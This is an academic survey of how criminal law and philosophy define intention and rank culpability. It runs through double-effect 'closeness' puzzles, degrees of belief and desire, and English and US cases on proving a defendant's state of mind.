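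The explorers can excuse themselves by asking which of the events they expect are necessary to their plan. To escape, they need to clear the opening by moving the man's body, and to move it they need the dynamite to break it up. The plan requires the body to come apart but doesn't require the man to die, because they would still escape if the pieces miraculously reassembled outside the cave and he walked home. They conclude that they foresaw his death but did not intend it. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls this the narrow conception of an intended means. On this conception, people intend as means only what they believe is strictly necessary for their ends, under the description that makes it necessary.

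The same reasoning applies to a man who beheads someone and says he meant to cut off the head but not to kill. If he wanted the head as a trophy, his plan required cutting through the neck but didn't require the death. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse, so Ferzan (2008), in *Beyond Intention*, uses decapitation to challenge the conventional view that people intend only the results that explain why they acted. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) begins with an old version of the intuition, a saying from the Talmud that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

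What an agent intends can be described more narrowly still. *What have I done?* (Chappell 2013) quotes a passage in which Anscombe imagines someone who claims merely to have moved a knife through a region of space, although a human neck plainly occupied that space. Jonathan Bennett observed in 1981 that a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale needs them only to seem dead until the war ends. Similarly, an heir who poisons his uncle needs only a death certificate. McMahan notes that very few ends strictly require anyone to be dead. On the narrow conception, then, almost the only people who intend to kill are those who want a death for its own sake.

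If courts accepted such excuses, the explorers and the beheader would still be guilty of killing knowingly, because they were practically certain that their victims would die. But in New Hampshire, the excuse could reduce a planned beheading from first-degree to second-degree murder.

### Whether the plan would have failed

Duff separates intended effects from side effects with what he calls the test of failure. The agent intends an expected effect only if the action would be a failure without it. Suppose a teacher gives Pat's essay the failing grade it deserves, knowing that this will hurt her, and is glad because she has annoyed him all term. If Pat does not mind, the teacher has still done what he set out to do, which was to grade the essay fairly. He therefore did not intend to hurt her, even though he expected to and liked the idea.

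The test works well for the warehouse fire. Suppose the building burns, the insurer pays, and the watchman had gone home early. An owner who wanted only the money will think his plan succeeded, but an owner who also meant the fire to kill the watchman will think that part of his plan failed.

In the cave and the beheading, however, the test supports the narrow description. The explorers would be delighted if the man survived, and the beheader would still have his trophy even if his victim somehow lived. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, objects that such miracles show only that the death was not the agent's end, and leave open whether it was his means. A burglar who breaks a window to get into a house would have been happy to find the door open, yet he breaks the window intentionally.

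Duff could reply that an action can succeed under one description and fail under another. Mrs Hyam might have succeeded in burning Mrs Booth's house but failed to frighten her out of town. If the window had not broken, the burglar would have failed to break it, even if he got in through the door. But if the man in the cave had survived, the explorers would likewise have failed to kill him, so the test cannot show whether they were trying to kill him.

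Duff's verdict on Mrs Hyam depends on the same choice of description. He says she intended to endanger the people in the house, as a way of frightening Mrs Booth, but did not intend to kill anyone. Yet to be frightened, Mrs Booth only had to believe she was in danger. If we apply the test strictly, Mrs Hyam intended neither the danger nor the deaths.

### Asking the agent how

Anscombe held that the facts about the means you choose "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) defends a theory of intentional action in her style. He argues that philosophers have exaggerated the closeness problem, and that the doctrine of double effect needs no separate rule about which harms are too close to an intended effect to count as side effects.

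One way to do without such a rule is to ask the agent how he means to achieve his result. If we ask Bennett's pilot how he will make the civilians seem dead, the obvious answer is that he will kill them. Fitzpatrick gives this answer and adds that a pilot with ordinary bombs has no other method. The heir, too, would have to say that he will get the death certificate by killing his uncle. In most planned killings the death comes before the benefit and produces it, so asking this question is enough to show that the killer intended the death.

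The question does not help with the cave, because the explorers do not blow the man to pieces by killing him. Nor does the beheader remove the head by killing its owner. Fitzpatrick concedes that the pilot can also fall back on a narrower answer, that he will make the civilians seem dead by hitting them hard enough with his bombs. In the cases that remain, the death accompanies a step in the plan but is not itself a step.

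### Defining "too close"

Foot thought that blowing a man up and killing him were too close for anyone to intend one without the other, but she asked what the criterion of closeness could be. One possible criterion is identity. Beheading a man and killing him might be a single action under two descriptions, like the pumping and the poisoning in Anscombe's example. But if a driver turns a runaway trolley away from a crowd and onto a side track, where it kills one man, then turning the trolley and killing the man are also a single action on this view. Fitzpatrick notes that if identity were enough, the driver would intend this death as much as the explorers intend the fat man's.

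Certainty is too broad a criterion for a similar reason. A pilot may be sure that bombing an arms factory will kill people who live nearby, but if that made their deaths intended, intending a result would be no different from knowing it will happen. Logical entailment is too narrow a criterion. It is logically possible to survive beheading, so intending to behead someone would not count as intending to kill them.

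Chappell doubts that any scale of closeness could work. People who bury a time capsule intend to put a tin in the ground and to tell the people of 2350 about their lives. They also know they are providing possible loot for thieves in the twenty-second century, but they do not intend that, although it lies between the two things they do intend.

McMahan points out that a criterion strict enough to count the pilot as intending to kill might also count people whom defenders of double effect want to excuse. He imagines someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Thomas Aquinas say she can intend only to stop the attacker, even if she is sure he will die. But if killing people is so close to making them seem dead that the pilot must intend both, then killing the attacker is probably so close to stopping him with a flame-thrower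 that she must intend both too.

Fitzpatrick's own criterion is whether what the agent aims at causes the harm or constitutes it. Turning the trolley causes a death further down the line, so the driver can aim at turning it without aiming at the death. The dynamite causes the fat man's body to fly apart, which is, or constitutes, his death rather than causing it. Fitzpatrick argues that explorers who know this cannot aim at blowing his body apart without aiming at his death, just as an archer cannot aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target. He makes an exception where the connection depends on other people's rules. A teacher can intend to give a student an F without intending to make the student ineligible for financial aid, even if university policy makes one amount to the other.

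This criterion counts the beheading as an intended killing, but it is less clear about slower deaths. Fitzpatrick describes a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, foreseeing that he may bleed to death later. The cut and the death are separate if he dies a day later, but it is hard to say whether they are if he dies within a minute. Fitzpatrick accepts that some cases are unclear and allows that an injury may constitute a death if the two are "nearly coincident", which brings back a kind of closeness in time.

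The criterion also gives an odd result for the warehouse. Fitzpatrick holds that when a bomb obliterates an area, destroying the area constitutes destroying the people in it. An owner who blew up his warehouse for the insurance, knowing the watchman was inside, would therefore seem to intend the death. If he burned it down instead and the smoke killed the watchman, he would merely foresee the death. He might be equally certain of the death and equally indifferent to it in both cases, so it is hard to believe that his choice of dynamite or petrol changes what he intended.

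Pruss (2020), in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*, rejects the principle behind Fitzpatrick's criterion. He argues that a person can intend a thing under one description but not under another, even when both describe the same thing. Someone who intends one thing and knows that it constitutes another therefore need not intend the other. His objection is strong if intentions guide planning in the way Bratman described. In one of Foot's examples, a judge frames an innocent man to calm a mob. If the man proves hard to hang, the judge must find another way to kill him, whereas the explorers would have no reason to kill a fat man who survived the blast.

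### Changing the question

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent meant to affect the victim, rather than whether the agent meant to harm him. On his version of double effect, deliberately involving people in something that serves one's purpose and harms them is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. The explorers deliberately use the dynamite on the man, so they fall under the stricter standard whether or not they intend his death, and so does the beheader. The warehouse owner who wants only the insurance does not fall under it, because his plan makes no use of the watchman. Quinn draws this distinction because using people in this way treats them as available for one's purposes.

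Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's account faces the same problem. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam sitting nearby, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse by making up a story about music there. On the way, a drunk driver kills Sam. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan and Sam died as a result, but nobody would compare Jack with a terrorist. Quinn could require that the harm come from the exact aspect of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. That would clear Jack, since only Sam's absence served his purpose and Sam died because of the drive. But the pilot could make the same defence, since only the appearance of death served his purpose. To treat the two cases differently, Quinn would have to say how closely the harm must be connected to the useful aspect of the involvement.

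A requirement that the agent foresee the harm would exclude Jack. Pruss includes such a requirement in stating Quinn's view, but still finds a gap in the view. If the explorers can describe their intention narrowly enough to leave out the man's death, they can also claim that they did not intend to affect him at all, only to disperse a cloud of molecules that happened to make up his body.

Quinn's proposal also doesn't settle whether the explorers had a purpose to cause death, which a jury would still have to decide under a statute that requires one. Legislators could instead make it a crime to deliberately involve people in something that one knows will kill them.

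### Broader content

Ferzan argues instead that an intention includes more than the words in which the agent thinks of it. Someone who intends to kill Sally intends to kill her in all the meanings that she has for him, perhaps as his neighbour, his rival and a living human being. This explains how a court can match an intention to "kill Sally" with a statute about killing a human being, even if the killer never thought of her in those words. It also suggests why the beheader intends to kill, since for him cutting off a person's head means killing that person.

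Ferzan then argues that if intentions include all these meanings, they include much that played no part in why the person acted. The beheader acted to get a trophy, and the death gave him no reason to do anything. She concludes that if reasons are what make one wrongdoer more culpable than another, the law must stop relying on intentions, which is an awkward result for grading. A purpose requirement is supposed to pick out an intention that both matches the statute and shows why the person acted. An intention with narrow content shows why he acted but almost never includes a death, and broadening the content to match the statute means the intention no longer shows why he acted.

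A broad account of what an intention includes also needs a limit. On the night of the fire, the owner thinks of the warehouse as the building with the watchman in it. If that description is part of his intention, he intends to burn a building with a man inside, and the distinction between purpose and knowledge begins to disappear. Anyone who wants to keep that distinction must explain why the intention to kill Sally includes "human being" but the intention to burn the warehouse does not include "with the watchman inside".

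### Shared descriptions of action

Chappell looks for the limit in the ordinary understanding of what counts as doing something. People cannot turn an action into whatever they like by silently describing it to themselves, just as English speakers cannot make a sentence mean whatever they like. Someone who points a gun he knows to be loaded at another person's head and pulls the trigger intends to kill, whatever he tells himself, because competent observers understand the act that way.

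This approach fits many ordinary cases. A cyclist may intend to get exercise and fresh air. If she is riding as fast as she can, she may also intend to beat her personal best, even if she thinks she probably won't. She does not intend to change the regional health statistics, though she is certain she will. People who know what a bicycle ride is can easily tell which of these effects she intends, even though no level of probability separates them. Chappell adds that, on the same shared understanding, cutting off a baby's head cannot be separated from killing it.

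The approach also resembles what a jury does. Its weakness is that competent speakers disagree. Chappell writes that no normal person would call turning the runaway trolley an act of killing without some qualification. Foot says that a driver in the same position would kill the man on the track. Chappell allows that conventions may leave some cases open, and replies that what we intend in those cases may be equally indeterminate. Another difficulty is that people may call an act an intentional killing partly because they condemn it. If so, calling it intentional would express their blame and could not also justify it.

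### Wrong victims, lucky results and single shots

When things go wrong, a court also has to decide how closely the result must match the plan. Suppose the warehouse owner sets his fire to kill the regular watchman, and a stand-in dies instead. The owner meant to kill the regular watchman, and he also meant to kill the man in the building, because he believed they were the same person. He succeeded only on the second description. Under a homicide statute, the victim need only be a human being, so the owner's mistake makes no difference.

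Some offences require a more detailed intention. Suppose a statute punishes the intentional killing of a police officer more severely. In Duff's terms, the fact that Pat is a policewoman is only a circumstance of "shooting Pat", but it is part of the result of "shooting a policewoman". A gunman who does not know she is a policewoman intends to shoot Pat but does not intend to shoot a policewoman. McMahan describes a pilot who intends to bomb the civilians in a city but not to bomb his cousins, because he does not know they are there. In all these examples, the statute or the question sets how detailed the intention must be, and the agent's beliefs determine whether his intention is that detailed.

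The way a victim dies can also differ from the plan. If the owner expects flames to kill the watchman and smoke kills him first, nobody would say that the killing was unintended. Many people would hesitate to call it intended if the watchman escaped the fire and died when his ambulance crashed. Ferzan observes that under the rules on proximate cause, which exclude results too remotely connected with the conduct, people can count as having done what they intended even when the result is not precisely what they aimed at. The owner might be equally satisfied with either death, so the limit seems to come from the law of causation, not from his state of mind.

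A result can also match a plan exactly but come about by luck. McMahan imagines a man who sends his rich uncle out to close the car windows in a storm, hoping lightning will strike him. The chance is one in a million, but lightning does strike the uncle. McMahan says the man's intention has, improbably, been fulfilled. Duff denies that people can intend results that depend too heavily on things they do not control. On his view, a beginner at darts can hope to hit a triple twenty but cannot intend to. Chappell disagrees and thinks that someone who deliberately enters a lottery and wins has won intentionally.

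Philosophers also disagree about how finely to divide the act itself. Moore defends a coarse-grained theory, on which Smith's killing of Jones is the same act as the curling of his finger on the trigger. Goldman, in *Action and Crime*, argues for a fine-grained theory on which these are two acts, because they can have different causes and effects. Suppose Ned plays the piano and thereby puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. His playing woke Molly, but his putting Dolly to sleep did not, so they cannot be the same act.

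The dispute matters for counting offences. If Smith kills Jones and Long with one shot, he seems to have committed two killings, which Goldman can explain more easily than Moore can. But on Goldman's view, a single punch could also be both a battery and an aggravated battery, and courts do not want to punish it twice. Goldman proposes grouping all the acts that come from one bodily movement, and barring punishment for both a greater offence and a lesser one included in it when they belong to the same group.

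Neither theory settles whether the beheader intended to kill. Even if beheading and killing are one act, he may intend it under only one description. If they are two acts, we still need a reason why he cannot intend one without the other.

### Cases that stay open

Philosophers disagree about the cave and the beheading, but most of their accounts give a definite answer in both cases. Such cases are also rare, and because the agents are practically certain that someone will die, courts can usually punish them for a knowing killing.

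Sudden violence is harder to classify. Suppose a man stabs another in the chest during a quarrel, wanting to hurt him, and has not thought about whether he will live. If we ask how he meant to hurt him, the answer is "by stabbing him", which does not include a death. If the victim survives, the attacker may feel relieved or disappointed an hour later, but neither feeling shows what he was trying to do when he struck. Fitzpatrick's criterion depends on how quickly the wound kills, which the attacker probably did not know. If we include everything the stabbing meant to him, we may find danger but not death. Chappell treats a shot at the head as showing an intention to kill and a shot at the knee as normally showing no such intention, but shared descriptions are less clear about a knife in the chest.

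Cases like this are probably much more common than ones like the cave. Bratman emphasized that people make partial plans and fill in the details when they need them, and someone who lashes out in anger doesn't need to decide anything beyond the blow. A poisoner leaves less undecided, because he has to choose a dose and will want to know whether it worked.

Even in a sudden attack, part of what the attacker intends may be definite. The man with the knife may clearly have meant to cause serious injury. As Duff notes, that intention is enough for murder in English law if the victim dies, so the jury does not have to decide whether he also meant to kill. If the victim survives, however, English law requires an intention to kill for attempted murder. An attacker whose intention covered neither death nor survival did not intend to kill, and no further evidence about his state of mind could show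 that he did.

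## Philosophical arguments: whether states of mind can rank culpability

Even if people agreed about what two offenders intended, they could still disagree about which one deserves the heavier sentence. That depends on the offenders' culpability, meaning how blameworthy they are for what they did rather than how much harm they caused. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be ranked by culpability based on their states of mind, and a court may need to know how culpable each offender is as well as how they rank.

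An ordinal comparison of culpability ranks cases, and a cardinal comparison also measures the gaps between them. In a decathlon, the finishing order in the 100 metres gives only a ranking, while the runners' times also show the gaps. To compare a sprint with a shot put, officials need a points table that converts seconds and metres to a single scale. Placing very different wrongs on one scale requires something like that table, including agreement about how much each wrong should count.

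The four levels of fault require only that culpability can be ranked among cases that are otherwise alike. Proportionate prison terms also depend on how much culpability differs. In New Hampshire, the maximum sentence rises from seven years for negligent homicide to thirty for manslaughter, which is proportionate only if the reckless killer is much more culpable than the negligent one. A judge who sentences people for different harms, done with different beliefs and for different reasons, needs at least a rough common scale, because one offender may be worse in one respect and better in another.

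### The case for the usual order

Duff discusses a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend these deaths, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone had survived. But if Barrett was certain that people would die, Duff would say he killed them intentionally, because their deaths gave him a strong reason not to explode the bomb and he has to answer for going ahead. Duff would count a killing as murder whether the killer intended the death or foresaw it as certain. He does distinguish aim from foresight when a person causes a serious injury and the victim dies of it. Duff would call this murder if the person aimed at the injury, but not if he merely foresaw it.

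One reason to think that aiming at a harm is worse than accepting it is that a person who aims at a harm can count it in favour of an act when it should count against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's death should count 100 points against an act. Someone who counts it as 40 points against falls short by 60, and someone who is indifferent to it falls short by 100. A killer who wants the death for its own sake might count it as 20 points in favour, falling short by 120. The order does not depend on the figures, because anyone who treats a death as a benefit is further from the right attitude than anyone who ignores it or treats it as a cost. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, which sets out this argument before criticizing it, quotes Thomas Nagel's description of such a person as "swimming head on against the normative current".

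Intentions also commit people to further acts. Bratman's account implies that an owner whose plan requires the watchman to die has to keep him inside, while an owner who merely expects the death does not. The same article adds that a fence around a victim would protect him from people who merely tolerate his death, but people who need his death would look for a way past it.

The case for ranking foreseen harm above risked harm is that the more likely a person thinks a death is, the less weight he can give it and still act for the same gain. Suppose he values what he hopes to gain at B, thinks the death has probability p, and gives it weight w. If he goes ahead, p × w is at most B, so w is at most B/p. If he was certain of the death and valued the gain at 100 points, he cannot have given the death a weight above 100. If he thought the risk was only 10 per cent, he could have given it a weight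 of up to 1,000.

### Intention as a sign of something else

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a person's intention indicates how she evaluates her situation: what she sees as a reason for acting, what she sees as a drawback, and what she thinks unimportant. On this view, an intention matters to blame because it is evidence of that evaluation, though the evidence is sometimes misleading.

Suppose two warehouse owners both want the insurance money, and both would let a watchman die to get it. In one warehouse, the watchman can reach the fire alarm from his chair, so the owner has to kill him before lighting the fire. In the other, the alarm is broken, and the watchman dies in the fire. The first owner kills purposely and the second knowingly, but they may give the same weight to a watchman's life. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* makes the general point that whether a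 harm serves as a means or occurs as a side effect depends partly on luck.

The article also argues that some purposeful killers show more concern for their victims than some reckless ones do. It cites the criminologists Angela Browne and Kirk Williams, who found that 75 to 93 per cent of the women in their study who had killed an intimate partner reported abuse by him. Many of them saw the killing as their only way out. Such a woman may regard the death as terrible and still go through with it, because what she hopes to escape is also terrible. The article contrasts her with a nightclub owner who locks a fire exit to avoid losing entry fees. Even if he thinks the chance of a fatal fire is only 1 per cent, he risks many lives for very little money.

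A defender of the usual order can reply that the woman would have tried again after a failed attempt, whereas the nightclub owner would have been glad to learn that nobody was hurt. According to the article, this is only half of what they would have done. She would have left without killing anyone if a shelter had taken her in, and he would have kept the door locked even if a cheap alternative had been available. Both replies are reasonable, and together they defeat the claim that every purposeful killing is worse than every reckless one. They do not lessen the blame for someone who kills out of malice, since he would not want a harmless alternative.

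### Three expected deaths against one

The numbers in this example are invented. A man steers a speedboat at a raft carrying five people, planning to swerve at the last moment for the thrill. He believes there is a 60 per cent chance that he will hit the raft and kill all five, and a 40 per cent chance that he will harm nobody. In a second case, a motorist's brakes fail. He can hit a wall, which he believes will break his leg, or swerve into a cyclist, who he is certain will die. He swerves into the cyclist.

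| | Boat driver | Motorist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of killing, as he sees it | 60% | 100% |
| People who would die | 5 | 1 |
| Expected deaths | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Reason for acting | A thrill, worth 6 points to him | Avoiding a broken leg, worth 300 points to him |
| Most that one life can have counted with him | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 points | 300 ÷ 1 = 300 points |
| Level of fault as to death | Recklessness | Knowledge |

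The four levels rank the motorist as worse. If the boat driver hits the raft, a jury could convict him of murder for showing extreme indifference to human life, but this would only bring him up to the motorist's level. Prosecutors could also charge him with five killings, though not if he happened to miss.

One reason to rank the motorist as worse is that he chose an outcome in which a particular person was sure to die, while the boat driver meant to miss and could hope that he would. Duff considers a version of Barrett who thought deaths probable but would not have exploded the bomb if he had been certain of them. Duff suggests that such a man is not wholeheartedly willing to kill, and the boat driver might say the same of himself.

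On the other side, the boat driver exposed people to three times as many expected deaths as the motorist did, and for a trivial reason. The motorist could have valued a life at up to 300 points and still acted as he did, but the boat driver cannot have valued one at more than two. These figures are only upper limits, so the motorist may have cared nothing for the cyclist. Duff also argues that a person who thinks a harm more likely than not expects it on balance and cannot call it bad luck when it happens, which counts against the boat driver. He leaves open which of his two arguments should prevail.

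The boat driver seems worse, more because of his reason for acting than because of the number of expected deaths. If the raft had carried one person, the expected deaths would have been 0.6, fewer than the motorist's, but risking someone's life for a thrill would still seem at least as bad as what the motorist did. If both men had been avoiding a broken leg and each had endangered one person, the motorist would be worse because he was certain. The order of the levels of fault therefore still holds for cases that are otherwise alike, but a person's level of fault cannot by itself rank cases that differ in other ways.

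The comparison holds even if the boat driver had no exact degree of belief. Suppose he thought only that he would "probably" hit the raft, and there is no fact about whether his confidence was nearer to 50 or 80 per cent. The expected deaths would then be between 2.5 and 4, which is more than the motorist's one, and would fall below one only if his confidence were below 20 per cent. The two cases can therefore have a definite order even though the boat driver's belief was indefinite. The size of the difference is still indefinite, since he risked anywhere from two and a half to four times as many deaths as the motorist.

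### Weighing risks against reasons

In *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*, Alexander and Ferzan restate a theory they first published in 2009 with contributions from Morse. They hold that there is only one crime, which varies in magnitude. A person commits it when his reasons clearly do not justify the risks he believes he is imposing on others. To measure those risks, a court would multiply each possible harm by the probability the offender assigned to it, and add up the results. It would then weigh the total against his reasons, which might be evil, antisocial, trivial, decent, or strong enough to justify or excuse the act.

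On this theory, knowledge and purpose are no longer separate levels of culpability. Knowledge is a belief that the probability of harm is close to 100 per cent, and a purpose to kill is usually a very bad reason for imposing a risk. The result does not matter either, so the boat driver would be equally culpable whether he hit the raft or missed it. He is more culpable than the motorist because he imposed more risk for a worse reason.

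In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, his 2010 review of the earlier book, Simons finds the arithmetic too simple. He describes two people who each want to kill him. Larry fires at point-blank range. Kim prefers a challenge, so she fires her only bullet from across the room, believing her chance of success is 30 per cent rather than 99. Simons doubts that Kim is significantly less culpable than Larry. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that both have evil reasons, but under their formula Larry still has more than three times as much risk to answer for.

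Simons also uses an example from Leo Katz. One driver speeding to hospital knowingly kills a pedestrian to save five passengers. Another creates a 20 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger. Simons thinks the certain killing is harder to justify. The first driver causes five times as many expected deaths as the second, but he also saves five times as many people, so a simple balance of risks and benefits cannot explain the difference. If Simons is right, culpability rises disproportionately as a risk approaches certainty, and multiplying probabilities by harms will not capture this.

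The theory also depends on detailed facts about what people were thinking. People who act on impulse rarely consider what might happen, let alone how likely it is. Alexander and Ferzan therefore accept "preconscious" awareness. If a driver runs a red light thinking only "this is dangerous", they count her as aware of whatever specific dangers she would have named after a moment's thought. Simons objects that there may be no definite answer to whether she was uneasy because she believed she might kill a pedestrian or because she believed she might dent a parked car. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, the answer could decide whether she gets a fine or life in prison. Her case is harder for the theory than the boat driver's, because he had a definite outcome in mind and only its probability was vague.

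A single crime might also seem too vague to guide anyone. Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?*, reject the suggestion that legislators should deal with this by creating proxy crimes, offences that stand in for culpable acts. A ban on owning machine guns is an example. They think vagueness has other remedies and that proxy crimes make punishment depart from culpability. In their 2009 book, they suggested that the legislature could fix weights for different interests and reasons and that judges could use a sentencing table. Simons expects that these measures would gradually recreate something like the present criminal codes. The measures would supply the missing points table, but its values would come from legislation, because an offender's state of mind doesn't show how many broken legs are equivalent to a death.

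### Separate scales for belief and desire

Simons had proposed a different reform in *Rethinking Mental States* (1992). He divided mental states into belief states, such as knowledge and awareness of risk, and desire states, such as purpose and indifference. The code's four levels rank both kinds on a single scale, although being certain of a death and wanting it are different sorts of fault. His approach lets a court compare states within each kind. Ferzan replied to him in *Don't Abandon the Model Penal Code Yet! Thinking through Simons's Rethinking* (2002), though she later joined Alexander in proposing to do without the four levels.

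Separate scales help explain cases that fit awkwardly into the code. Simons describes a courier who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his suitcase contains illegal drugs. The courier could easily check, but does not, because he wants to stay in the gang and keep his profits. Simons thinks this courier may be about as culpable as one who is 90 per cent sure. Simons would judge him less harshly if he took the same risk only to show friendship to someone he admired.

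But two scales do not always yield one ranking. The motorist ranks worse on belief because he was certain, while the boat driver ranks worse on desire because he cared so little about the people on the raft. Ranking them overall requires deciding how much indifference makes up for how much doubt.

Simons's proposal is also more vulnerable than the others to ties between interpretations. The warehouse owner, for example, might be interpreted as confident and caring little for the watchman, or as doubtful and caring more. If nothing decides between these interpretations, there is no fact about where he stands on either scale. But rough positions are enough to rank two people when one is clearly worse on both scales.

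### Gradual differences and sudden penalties

Suppose that culpability does increase by small degrees. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, objects that the law often responds to small differences with large jumps in punishment. A dimmer switch brightens a room gradually as someone turns it, which Kolber calls a smooth relationship. An ordinary switch does nothing until it reaches a certain point and then turns the light fully on, which he calls bumpy. A flat $100 speeding fine is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, while selling them one foot beyond that distance adds nothing.

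The boundary between knowledge and recklessness is also bumpy. In New Hampshire, a man who is just confident enough that his act will kill someone to count as practically certain can face life in prison, while a man who is slightly less confident normally faces at most thirty years. According to Kolber, such jumps in punishment produce rounding errors, which can mean extra years in prison. He accepts that the jumps may sometimes be worth having because they save time, limit discretion or give people clear notice, but he thinks the law has more of them than it needs.

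A law under which sentences rose gradually with an offender's confidence could require less exact knowledge of people's minds than the present law does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a knowing or reckless killer served four months for each percentage point of confidence that his victim would die. If his confidence was somewhere between 90 and 95 per cent, and there was no fact about where in that range it lay, his sentence would be uncertain by twenty months. Under the present law, if practical certainty began at 93 per cent, the same vagueness could determine whether he served thirty years or life.

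This advantage disappears if there is nothing to measure. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) argues that nobody can meaningfully draw the line between manslaughter and reckless murder without a shared way of representing amounts of recklessness, or at least knowledge of the consequences of drawing it in a particular place. A sliding scale also needs the first of these, since a judge cannot convert recklessness into months in prison without some unit for it. Knowledge of the consequences is easier to provide, because jurors who knew the maximum sentences could ask whether a particular killer deserved more than thirty years, and so judge him directly against a penalty.

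Kolber's criticism also assumes that deserved punishment rises gradually. He argues that the leading theories of punishment generally imply this, but Simons's hospital example suggests that it may rise very steeply close to certainty. A steep rise would justify a large difference in punishment between a killer who was certain and one who was 80 per cent sure, but not an enormous difference between two killers whose confidence differed by a single percentage point.

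### Blame that depends on concern

Quality-of-will theorists try to judge people's attitudes to others without giving the levels of fault any importance of their own. P. F. Strawson, whose work inspired this approach, observed that equally painful injuries may mean different things depending on whether the person who caused them was trying to help the victim, was contemptuously indifferent to him, or wanted to injure him. In *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, Antill contrasts the code's levels of fault with a related view, on which people's culpability depends on how well their reasoning responds to reasons.

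Judgments of this kind do not require exact degrees of belief. Knowing whether a person treated the harm as attractive, irrelevant or regrettable is enough to distinguish malice, indifference and reluctance. But these attitudes are themselves intentional states, and a wrongdoer may be reluctant on some days and callous on others. Simons adds that feelings alone do not settle culpability. A woman who plays Russian roulette with a friend may love him and be devastated when he dies, but her choice to pull the trigger is still culpable.

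*Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* proposes a test that relies on choices instead. A court would consider whether the offender would have avoided the harm if she could have reached her goal another way, even at some sacrifice to herself. The article's main examples include the policeman Derek Chauvin, who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes during an arrest, although he had many safer ways to restrain him. The test requires a fact about what Chauvin would have done in other circumstances, but not a figure for how likely he thought it was that Floyd would die. What a person did when she had real alternatives can often be evidence of such a fact, as when a woman went to the police and to her family before she killed her husband. If the person had no alternatives, the answer may be much less definite, and someone must still decide how large a sacrifice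 she should have been willing to accept.

Blame for negligence requires even less, but Alexander and Ferzan think it unjust. They imagine Sam and Ruth, who leave their small child in a bath that is still filling while they greet dinner guests. Both know that the child will be in danger if they do not return, and correctly believe they have plenty of time. They become absorbed in impressing the guests and forget the child, with tragic consequences. Alexander and Ferzan argue that once Sam and Ruth had forgotten, they had no control over whether they remembered, so they do not deserve punishment.

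Simons disagrees. He compares an inattentive person with someone who has the same beliefs but also the powers of attention, reasoning and self-control that the community can fairly expect. A driver who looks away from the road to change a CD may not think of danger, but he knows that he is driving and changing a CD, and he could easily have paid attention. Simons would punish a lapse as a crime only if it involved a serious moral fault. A jury could judge Sam and Ruth more culpable than the driver without measuring anyone's confidence, because the parents had much longer to remember and knew that their child was in a filling bath.

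## Court decisions: how judges define and prove a state of mind

In most trials for fraud or murder, unlike in judgments of carelessness, the jury has to find that the defendant actually had a particular intention or belief. The judge has to tell the jurors what would count as having it.

### Plans and opinions as facts

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company invited the public to lend it money. Their prospectus said the loans would pay for buildings, horses and vans, and for developing the company's trade in fish. In fact the directors wanted the money to pay urgent debts. A lender sued them for deceit, which requires a false statement of fact. The Court of Appeal held that a statement about one's own plans could be a statement of fact. Lord Justice Bowen said that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though it may be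 very difficult to prove. In a later fraud case, which Duff quotes, Bowen added that a court "must look into" a man's mind before it can find fraud against him.

In *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former bank traders for conspiring to manipulate benchmark interest rates, which were based on estimates that banks submitted each day. The trial judges had told jurors that an estimate influenced by the bank's trading interests could not, as a matter of law, be genuine. The Supreme Court held that whether someone genuinely held the opinion he submitted was a question of fact, which the judges should have left to the juries.

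Neither case required a fine distinction. Paying debts is different from buying horses, and an estimate either matches what the person submitting it thinks or does not. *Cunliffe v Goodman* (1950), a dispute over repairs, was harder because the landlord had not settled her plans. The tenant did not have to pay for certain repairs if the landlord intended to demolish the building. She had applied for the necessary licences, but she might not get them and the project might not be profitable. Lord Asquith held that people intend something only if they have decided to bring it about, as far as they can, and have a reasonable prospect of doing so. The landlord therefore did not yet intend to demolish anything. His rule gives a definite answer even for people who are still wavering, because it counts them as having no intention.

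### How likely a death must seem

In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. Judges spent nearly forty years deciding whether this includes oblique intention, which means bringing about a result that one foresees as virtually certain but does not aim at. For example, a warehouse owner who burns his building for the insurance, sure that the watchman will die, has an oblique intention to kill.

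The courts began with a much wider rule. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961), a constable told Smith, who had stolen goods in his car, to stop. Smith accelerated with the constable clinging to the side, and swerved through traffic until the constable fell in front of another car and died. The trial judge told jurors they could infer that Smith intended serious harm if any reasonable person would have realized that such harm was likely. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, approved this direction. In *R v Moloney* (House of Lords, 1985), Lord Bridge explained that the ruling had turned an old rule of thumb, that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts, into a presumption that no evidence could rebut. Smith's own thoughts about the danger no longer mattered. Parliament reversed the rule in 1967, and since then juries have had to decide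 from all the evidence what the defendant himself intended or foresaw.

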